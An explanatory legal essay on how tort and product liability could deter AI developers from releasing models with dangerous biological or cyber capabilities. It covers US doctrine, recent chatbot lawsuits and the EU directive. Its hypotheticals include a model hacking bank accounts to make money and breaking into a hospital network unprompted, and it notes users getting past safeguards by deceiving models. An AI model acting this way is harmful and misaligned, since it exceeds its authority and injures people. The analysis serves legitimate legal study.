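# Product liability and dangerous AI capabilities: what lawsuits can deter, and where damages fall short

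## What tort law is and how it is meant to deter

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people who have suffered harm sue whoever caused it for money. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Car accidents, medical malpractice and trespass can all lead to tort suits. Product liability is the part of tort law that makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products.

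Under tort law, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey point out in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer from the research organisation RAND, that this duty binds AI developers even if no legislature ever writes liability rules for them. American law so far requires little of developers before they release a model. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan expects tort law to be the main means of governing the most capable models for as long as that remains the case.

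A successful suit compensates the victim. It may also deter, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. It is uncertain whether this kind of deterrence works for the gravest things an AI model might do, such as helping someone start an epidemic or taking part in a nationwide cyberattack. The answer depends largely on ordinary tort doctrine and some simple arithmetic.

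### Who sues whom

The person who brings a lawsuit is the claimant (called the "plaintiff" in American courts), and the person or company being sued is the defendant. In August 2025, for example, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenage boy who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a California court. According to Ramakrishnan, the estate alleges that the chatbot encouraged the boy and that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps to make it safe.

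In a case like this, the judge decides questions of law, such as whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty, and the jury decides questions of fact, such as whether the defendant failed to meet it. Most viable claims settle before then because both sides want to avoid paying for a long trial. A settlement still costs the defendant money, so the threat of a suit can influence a company even if no court rules on the claim.

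Judges have made most American tort law case by case. Each of the fifty states has its own version, which its legislature can change. A large attack would injure people in many states at once. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect that the developer would face costly suits in several jurisdictions, possibly under different liability rules.

Several companies or people may also handle a model before it injures anyone. The developer is the company that trains it, and the deployer is the company or person that puts it to use. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro, discussed a case in which one company builds a large model, another trains it further for a particular task, and a third sells the result. The victim might be able to sue all three. Weil said most states apply "joint and several liability," under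 which the victim can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, and that defendant can then recover shares from the others. In other states, each defendant owes only the share that matches its fault.

### What the claimant must prove

Negligence is the default basis for tort liability. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury was not too remote a consequence of the breach. The standard of proof is "more likely than not".

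A duty of care is usually easy to establish when someone has suffered bodily injury or property damage. But courts bar most tort claims for purely financial loss under the economic loss rule, and they allow claims for purely emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the customer has no negligence claim against the developer or anyone else.

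Under California's standard instruction on breach, jurors decide for themselves how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. They can consider industry practice, so skipping a safety test that most competitors run is strong evidence against a developer. Breaking a safety statute is even stronger evidence. Courts tend to treat compliance with regulations as necessary for reasonable care but not sufficient, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

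To prove causation under the but-for test, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's breach, not merely that the defendant's model did the damage. If the developer's breach was leaving out a round of testing, the claimant must show that the testing would have changed the outcome, for instance because the developer would have found the flaw and held the model back. Weil considers this a serious obstacle, since nobody can trace the relevant chain of causes through a model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan answers that judges have eased the burden before. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, the customer can seldom prove that he would have heeded a warning, and some courts presume that he would have. It is uncertain whether courts will be as generous about missing safety tests.

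The last element, proximate cause, excludes liability for remote consequences, which in practice are mostly those the defendant could not have foreseen. A crime committed with the defendant's product may be excluded for that reason, although most American courts now accept liability where the misuse was reasonably foreseeable.

Van der Merwe and colleagues give three examples of how a negligence suit against an AI developer might arise:

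- Researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages machines around the world.
- A user tells a released model to make money, and the model does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended.
- A company releases a model without properly checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal builds a destructive worm that he could not have built or used without it.

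They claim only that the developer is plausibly liable in each case, because courts had decided almost nothing about general-purpose models at the time of writing.

Under strict liability, the claimant must prove causation and loss but not a lack of care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two examples. If a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, or rubble from a dynamite blast hits you, the neighbour or the blaster has to pay however careful they were. American courts reserve this rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that stay highly risky even when done carefully. In deciding what qualifies, a judge weighs the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and its value to society. Weil would treat the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that a court could conceivably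 do so, but note that judges are reluctant to add to the list and usually refuse to apply strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it.

Product liability mixes fault-based and strict rules, in proportions that vary by state. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A manufacturing defect is a mistake in one unit, such as a badly assembled brake, while a design defect is a flaw in every unit. To prove a design defect, the claimant usually points to a safer design that was feasible and worth its cost (the risk-utility test), though some courts ask whether the product was less safe than consumers are entitled to expect (the consumer expectations test). A missing or inadequate warning can also make a product defective.

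Courts adopted strict liability for products partly because injured people had trouble proving what caused a defect. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Justice Roger Traynor of California explained that an injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process well enough to find the cause. Someone injured by an AI model could face the same difficulty. But courts have not settled whether a model is a product, and on Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

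### Compensatory and punitive damages

A claimant who wins normally receives compensatory damages, a sum meant to cover the loss. In theory, the sum is large enough that the victim would be indifferent between being injured and compensated, and never being injured. Some losses, such as lost wages, are easy to calculate. For others, especially pain and suffering, jurors decide on a figure after hearing experts disagree.

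Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensatory damages, to punish the defendant or to deter others. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American doctrine, reserves them for outrageous conduct, which includes reckless indifference to other people's rights but not ordinary carelessness. The judge decides whether they are available, and the US Constitution limits their size relative to the compensatory award. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers could expose themselves to punitive damages fairly easily, for example by defending the release of a dangerous model on the grounds that they had no means of reducing the danger.

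The distinction between compensatory and punitive damages matters for deterrence because compensatory damages already equal the harm. If every victim sued and collected in full, the defendant would pay for all the harm it caused, and the economic argument would not require punitive damages. They become relevant where some of the harm would never reach a court or would be too large for the defendant to pay.

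### The two harms at issue

The most serious harms under discussion are a biological attack in which an AI model helped the attacker, and a large cyberattack carried out by a person using a model or by a model alone. The leading developers treat both capabilities as real. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the individual steps. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month. Anthropic (2026) treats it as meeting the CB-1 threshold, which means significant help to people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons, but concludes that it does not meet CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic's documentation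 for a sister model explains that CB-2 would require a model to substitute for rare expert talent.

The CB-1 classification is more a precaution than a measurement. In its summary for the sister model, Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model gives a person that much "uplift", meaning extra ability to do harm. Even so, a developer that has published a warning about what its model can do will find it awkward to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect such acknowledgements to count in a claimant's favour. OpenAI has publicly named malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as separate routes to severe harm.

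### Why having to pay should produce care

The economic case for liability starts from externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. The price a customer pays OpenAI for a model reflects what the model is worth to the customer and what it costs the company to run, but not the risk to a hospital whose computers the customer might use it to attack. A developer that considers only its own revenue and costs will therefore spend too little on preventing such attacks.

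Liability makes the developer pay for the hospital's loss. An actor that must pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution prevents, and skip those that cost more. Economists regard this as the right result because they aim to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, not to eliminate accidents.

American lawyers know the same comparison as a test of negligence, the Learned Hand formula. Judge Learned Hand set it out in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case about a barge that broke adrift in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Write B for the burden of a precaution, P for the probability of the accident and L for the size of the loss. The defendant was negligent if it left out the precaution although

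B < P × L.

Where the precaution only makes the accident less likely, P stands for the reduction in probability.

For example, a developer might be about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion loss, and a $4 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.5%. Here B is $4 million and P × L is 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. With no liability, the developer saves $4 million by leaving it out, and other people bear an expected loss of $20 million. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $20 million in damages without the safeguard. With it, the expected total falls to $14 million ($4 million for the safeguard and $10 million in damages), so the developer buys it.

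Under a negligence rule, the company has an even stronger reason to buy the safeguard. Installing it counts as reasonable care, so the company owes nothing for the remaining risk and pays only $4 million in total, rather than facing expected damages of up to $20 million.

A second safeguard would cost the developer $15 million and lower the chance from 0.5% to 0.1%. The expected saving is 0.4% of $2 billion, or $8 million, so the developer would decline the safeguard under either rule. A jury that followed Hand's formula would not find the refusal negligent.

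Nobody outside the company has to know beforehand which safeguard is the right one. Weil told AXRP that he sees this as the chief advantage of liability, because it leaves the search for safety measures to the companies, which have most of the expertise. Jury awards don't have to be precise either. They only need to roughly follow the risk on average, because the developer decides based on what it expects to pay.

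### Care and activity

Both rules led the developer to the same safeguard, but the remaining $10 million of expected harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence. This difference does not affect how carefully the developer makes any one release, but it can affect how many releases it makes. Steven Shavell, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, calls these the level of care and the level of activity.

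Suppose the developer is considering three releases. All three have the risk and the first safeguard described above, but each is worth a different amount to the developer.

| Release | Profit before safety costs | After negligence costs ($4m) | After strict liability costs ($14m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40m | $36m | $26m |
| B | $20m | $16m | $6m |
| C | $8m | $4m | −$6m |

The developer goes ahead with all three under negligence, but drops C under strict liability because C's profit is less than the harm it is expected to cause. Ramakrishnan, citing Shavell, gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. He drives carefully, so he is not negligent, and hardly any judge would let a jury hold him liable for the extra miles. Under strict liability he would have to pay for any accident he caused, however carefully he drove, so he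 would take the prettier route only when it was worth the added danger to pedestrians.

Weil draws on this distinction to argue for strict liability for frontier AI. In his view, negligence cases examine only particular precautions, so they cannot reach the decision to release a model whose dangerous behaviour nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong as a matter of law. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent, and courts have reasoned this way before. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes throw out such claims, often because social custom permits the activity, as it does scenic drives, but he sees no comparable custom that permits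 the release of dangerous AI systems.

*Lance* supports Ramakrishnan's argument most strongly when the product is one that nobody should use. Release C is a harder case because it is a useful model with every worthwhile safeguard in place and a 0.5% chance of disaster. A jury might well find that the developer had acted reasonably, but strict liability would still change the decision whether to release the model.

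Strict liability might change the decision for the worse, because the $8 million is only what the developer earns. If companies using the model to repair their own software gained another $15 million that they never paid for, release C would be worth $23 million to society against $14 million in costs, and strict liability would have stopped a worthwhile release. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence mainly for this reason, since a court judging what was reasonable can consider benefits to people other than the developer. The objection is stronger when the developer captures less of the model's value, and that will differ from one release to the next.

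### The argument in four premises

The worked example rests on several unstated assumptions, and the case for deterring AI developers through lawsuits depends on them too.

1. The law makes the developer liable. A court has to find that the developer was careless, that its model was defective or that strict liability applies, and must not treat an attacker's crime as the end of the developer's responsibility.
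2. Victims can prove their losses, and can prove what caused them. The example shows how close this can be. The safeguard halves the risk, so half of the accidents would have happened even with it, and a claimant who has only those statistics cannot show that its absence was more likely than not the cause.
3. The developer can pay. A large company might find $2 billion; no company could pay for every death in a pandemic.
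4. The developer responds by taking care. Its managers have to see the risk of a suit before the release, take it seriously, and decide that the best answer is to spend the $4 million on the safeguard.

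## Whether an AI model is a product, and when it is defective

Product liability seems the easiest way to establish the first premise, that the law makes the developer liable, because under its strict versions the claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. But it covers only products, and for decades American courts held that much of what computers deliver is not a product.

### Software as a service and as speech

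Most states took their product liability rules from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which doesn't define "product" but gives examples that include a car, a water heater and a chair. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, can count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. A company that runs software on its own servers for a monthly fee can argue that it sells a service, as an accountant does, in which case a customer harmed by the software would normally have to prove negligence.

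The other difficulty was that courts were reluctant to treat content as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. Courts likewise rejected product claims that blamed video games, films and *Dungeons & Dragons* books for violence. A model that explains a laboratory procedure conveys ideas, as the encyclopedia did, but it can also be used as a technical tool, like a chart.

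Suits against technology companies often failed because definitions of "product" left out algorithms, according to a lawyer interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot User's Death Spurs Legal Query*. The social media litigation loosened those definitions, but courts still disagreed. In *Social Media Cases*, a California state ruling, Kuhl (2023) held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them. Soon afterward, in her *Order granting and denying in part*, a federal judge in California rejected an "all or nothing" answer and examined each function that the claimants called defective.

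### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In May 2025 a federal court in Florida had to decide how product liability applies to a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell, had killed himself after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented personalities. She sued the app's maker and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true.

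Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about what the characters said, and also that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that these design choices had made the harmful conversations possible. She also allowed the claims for failure to warn and negligence to proceed, finding that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app.

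She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model originated at Google and that Google helped build it into the app. Eric Goldman, a law professor, worries that any company supplying a model for someone else's app could become strictly liable for what the app does. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he also calls the line between an app's defects and its expression illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He thinks intangible things should never count as products.

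His objection is stronger for a dangerous capability than it was for Sewell's app. An age check is easy to describe without mentioning any conversation, but when a model helps someone with a pathogen, the harm comes from the information itself. A developer will compare the model's answer to a page in a textbook. The claimant will reply that the complaint is about a missing filter or a poorly tested refusal, which are engineering choices. Conway's reasoning is consistent with that reply, but she never had to consider it.

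Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and one trial judge's ruling under Florida law does not bind other courts.

### The suits that followed

The rulings reported since then in *Raine v. OpenAI* and *St. Clair v. xAI* concern procedure. In February 2026, an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy, 2026) coordinated *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI in California. Despite its title, the order doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists that question as unsettled and reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. The article counts twelve coordinated cases.

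One of the twelve involves a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. The executor of her estate sued in state court, and the representative of his estate sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let the two suits proceed in parallel in April 2026, partly because harm to a third person and harm to the user raise different questions.

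Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued xAI in New York over sexualised fake images of her made with its chatbot Grok. Her claims include defective design, a manufacturing defect and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). xAI sued her in Texas, alleging that she broke its terms of service by going to court in New York, and a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss that suit, according to Law360's *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*. Even if Grok is a product, New York law may require her to show physical injury for product liability. In December 2025 a federal court dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings on that reading of New York law, according to Mondaq.

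Florida's attorney general included a strict liability claim in his June 2026 suit against OpenAI (National Law Review, *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability*, 2026). The closest analogue to a dangerous-capability case is a group of suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT helped a user attack strangers. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT cannot be a product, let alone a defective one (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The claimants amended their complaints, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

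### Free speech and section 230

A developer can accept that its model is a product and still argue that the Constitution or a federal statute bars the suit. The constitutional argument relies on the First Amendment, which protects both speech and the right to receive it. In *Garcia*, Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but said she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the words were speech. She asked whether a human had made any expressive choice in producing them.

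Her critics disagree. Goldman thinks it is plainly wrong to deny that strings of words are speech, AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was wrong, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. They are probably right that a model's sentences are speech of some kind, but speech can still give rise to liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. No AI developer is likely to concede that, so the case helps claimants less than it first seems to.

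The more promising reply is that the claim concerns design. A court took this view when it upheld a verdict against Meta in the social media litigation. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* quotes the court's conclusion that the Supreme Court's leading decision on platforms had not addressed harm from design features. In a case against the game platform Roblox, a Los Angeles judge ruled that choices about age verification are not expressive, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox loses bid to halt Los Angeles County child safety lawsuit*. In an earlier Roblox case, *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois court instead treated the features that make a game engaging as protected expression. OpenAI also raised free speech in the Florida shooting suits, and one claimant answered that the First Amendment does not protect the company's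 conduct, according to Capriel (2026), *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which protects a forum from most suits over its users' posts. A chatbot's answer is harder to fit into the statute because the model composes it. According to Bloomberg Government, a federal appeals court has held that TikTok's algorithmic recommendations were the company's own speech and outside section 230, even though TikTok had only selected other people's videos. If that reasoning holds, a developer whose model writes the text has a weaker defence than TikTok did.

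Courts have had few chances to rule on how section 230 applies to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that the *Garcia* court did not address it. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, says the statute could be tested by three teenagers' suit over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs.

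The two defences also conflict. A developer that claims the output as its own speech strengthens its First Amendment argument but gives up section 230. If it attributes the output to users or to the people who wrote the training data, it can still invoke section 230 but must rely on other people's right to speak or listen. Goldman noticed that the *Garcia* defendants had argued from listeners' rights, which let them avoid saying who the publisher was. That position is harder to hold in a defamation case, because the false statement is itself the wrong. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to have such a case dismissed.

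### Is the model defective?

Suppose a malicious user gets past the safeguards of a model that the developer runs on its own servers, receives significant help obtaining a pathogen, and releases it. A bystander falls ill and sues the developer. Even if the court accepts that the model is a product and that the user's crime does not end the developer's responsibility, which is a separate dispute, the bystander still has to show that the model was defective.

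Claimants like to allege a manufacturing defect, where a unit departs from its intended design, because they do not have to propose a safer design. This category would fit if one server had been running without its filter by mistake, but it fits badly if the same trick works on every copy of the model, since every copy is then as the developer built it. The bystander could argue that the developer intended the model to refuse, so the model departed from its design. A court would probably resist this argument because it would let almost any design failure pass as a manufacturing defect.

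*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raine family relies on the consumer expectations test to prove a design defect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited this test to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge a product's design. The test suits the Raines' case because jurors have some idea of how a chatbot ought to treat a suicidal boy. In the pathogen case, the user is the attacker, whose expectations are irrelevant. The public presumably expects a chatbot not to help start an epidemic, but it may not expect the safeguards to withstand weeks of skilled effort, and jurors have no everyday experience to help them decide.

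The bystander will therefore likely have to rely on the risk-utility test, which usually requires proposing a safer design. California is more generous to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant there shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

A failure-to-warn claim would not help the bystander much, because warnings work by letting people protect themselves. Sewell's mother alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known of its dangers, and Conway found that sufficient. In the pathogen case, the attacker is looking for a dangerous capability, so a notice that the model can help with pathogens would give him no reason to stop and might attract him. The bystander would never see it. A warning could help only if it reached somebody able to intervene, such as a company deploying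 the model or a laboratory supplier screening orders, and the bystander would then have to show that this party would have acted on it in time.

### What a safer design would cost

The user got past existing safeguards, so the bystander needs to identify a better one. One successful attack proves little by itself, just as a burglary does not show that the lock was badly designed. The test is whether a feasible change would have reduced the risk by enough to justify its cost.

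The developer could have filtered the most dangerous biological material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted extensive retraining on the missing material, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so filtering protects less once a model can search the web. Filtering also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need. A court could not assume that results from small models carry over to the largest ones.

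An output classifier is a second model that checks answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and found that it raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. At that rate, the system wrongly refuses about 3,800 more of every million harmless requests. These refusals are spread unevenly, and a biologist will meet far more of them than a novelist will.

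Vetted access would keep the classifier strict for the public and relax it for people whose identity and work the developer has checked. That recovers much of the lost usefulness, but it takes staff time, delays legitimate work and disadvantages researchers without a well-known institution. An attacker might also pass the check or steal an approved account.

Claimants can help prove that a safeguard was feasible by pointing to the defendant's other safeguards. The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents of an epilepsy patient who died after allegedly following ChatGPT's plan to stop her medication make a similar comparison. Their lawyers cite OpenAI's published rules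 for model behaviour, which give the copyright restriction more weight than the guidance on medical advice, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports. A developer that protected one model against biological misuse but not another would be open to the same argument. The argument is weaker where the two tasks differ technically, since matching a known song lyric is easier than recognising a dangerous question in biology.

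The answer changes when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier, retrain it to stop refusing, and ignore any vetting of users. The developer cannot recall the copies. Of the three designs, only filtering the training data carries over to the downloaded model. The bystander could argue that the safer design was the same model kept on the developer's servers. The developer would reply that this is a different product, because its customers wanted a model they could alter and run in private. Courts are reluctant to find a whole category of product defective, and many states also limit a maker's liability for harm caused by later modifications. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the limits on product liability's scope. A developer that publishes its weights therefore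 has arguments that a developer that keeps control of them lacks, even though it has fewer ways to prevent the harm.

### Models still inside the company

Product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. A model still being tested on the developer's own computers has not reached any customer. If it escapes during testing and injures a stranger, that person may have no product claim. Ramakrishnan counts internal deployment as another gap in the doctrine.

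A negligence claim remains possible, because the duty to take reasonable care does not depend on a sale. The claimant could argue that the developer failed to isolate the model properly, monitor it or limit its access to the internet. The claimant could also argue, at least in theory, that the testing was an abnormally dangerous activity. That claim would avoid one common objection, because the developer had not sold the model and still controlled it. The economic loss rule would still bar claims by many businesses that lost only money.

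### Strict liability against negligence

Weil's proposal to treat frontier development as abnormally dangerous would fill this gap. For released models, it would also spare claimants from having to identify a safer design and prove that its absence caused the harm. In the earlier example, a claimant with only statistics could not prove that the lack of the $4 million safeguard caused the loss. The $15 million safeguard would have prevented 80% of the remaining accidents, which is enough to prove causation, but leaving it out was not negligent. Under strict liability, the claimant would only have to show that the model caused the loss.

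The proposal depends on frontier development meeting the legal definition. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the risk must stay high even when everyone involved, not only the developer, takes care. A model that breaks into computers on its own may meet this test if its developer does not know how to train the behaviour out. The pathogen case is more doubtful, because the user did not take care. A federal appeals court relied on much the same distinction in *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), when it refused to treat handgun marketing as ultrahazardous.

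The activity must also be uncommon. Few companies train frontier models, which favours Weil, but OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to IBTimes UK. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats sending electricity through wires as common even though few companies do it. Weil could answer that the relevant activity is training a new and more capable model, which is quite different from operating a familiar one. Much would depend on how a judge described the activity.

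Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts usually refuse to impose this form of liability once a maker has sold the dangerous object. That objection is weaker for hosted models, because the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can change or withdraw it at any time. It applies in full to open weights, so Weil's rule might cover developers that keep control of their models but not those that release the weights, unless courts treated publication itself as the dangerous activity.

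Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule but change it in two ways. First, he would extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Second, he would borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability. Under that doctrine, if a new car's steering fails and the crash destroys the evidence, the jury may infer a defect from the failure itself, provided other causes are unlikely. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness in the same way. If a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or plainly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

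This would help most when a model acts on its own. If a model hacked into bank accounts to make money, as in the earlier example, the claimant would not need to find out from the company's records which test was missing. This approach would help less in the pathogen case. A human expert who knowingly gave the same help would be an accomplice, but an expert whom the user had deceived about the purpose might be innocent, and deceiving a model is a common way to get past its safeguards. The bystander would have to rely on expectations of safe performance, which again raises the question of how much resistance anyone is entitled to expect.

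The inference is also weaker for models than for cars. Jurors can infer a defect from failed steering because well-made steering hardly ever fails. Nobody has comparable experience of well-made frontier models, and even a careful developer's model may misbehave. A jury that inferred carelessness from every serious malfunction would in effect be applying something close to strict liability. Still, Ramakrishnan's version would be a smaller step for judges than Weil's, because it extends doctrines they already use and lets the developer prove that it was careful.

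### The European Union's directive

The EU's Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 directive, expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over a network. Its recitals mention AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers. Information as such is still not a product, so defendants may raise the argument about content again in another form. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A large company that publishes model weights to support its business could have trouble qualifying for that exclusion.

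Liability is strict, so the claimant does not have to prove fault, but the product must still be defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after release and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. In the pathogen case, a developer would argue that foreseeable use includes misuse only if it is not unreasonable, a description that fits a distracted machine operator better than a determined attacker. The bystander would reply that the public is entitled to expect protection against such attackers.

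The rules on evidence favour claimants more than most American ones do. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply with such an order, if the product broke mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely can have them presumed. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

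Only natural persons can claim. They can recover for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and for the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If a cyberattack disabled a hospital, an injured patient could be covered, but the hospital would have to claim for its own losses under other law. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

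A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This development-risk defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, so a company's own ignorance does not excuse it. The defence might protect the developer of a model with a wholly unexpected ability, but it would be difficult to use for a capability that the developer had measured and described in its safety report. Member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

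The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Models released earlier stay under the 1985 regime, although a substantial modification can make an old model count as a new product. Member states must write the new rules into national law by the same date, which matters because an individual cannot sue a private company under a directive alone. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. The new directive no longer lets countries cap a producer's total liability for identical products with the same defect. German law had set that cap at €85 million for death and personal injury.

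## Harm done through another person's crime or by the model itself

A claimant who proves that a model was defective, or that its developer was careless, must still show that this failure caused the injury. In the pathogen case, the developer will blame the user who released the pathogen. In another case, a model that nobody has told to attack anything might break into a hospital's network and shut it down, and a patient might die because treatment comes too late. The developer would then have no criminal to blame, but there may also be nobody who had the state of mind that the hacking statutes require.

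The developer's ordinary duty of care covers both the bystander and the patient. American courts are much less willing to impose a duty to protect people from someone else's wrongdoing, and usually require a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim. In the pathogen case, the bystander will therefore argue that the developer supplied dangerous help, and the developer will argue that it merely failed to stop a criminal.

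### Crimes committed with lawful products

Courts once treated almost any deliberate crime as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that ends the responsibility of anyone who was careless earlier. Most now ask whether the crime was foreseeable. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because that crime was likely. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room is not excused if the stranger steals the guest's belongings.

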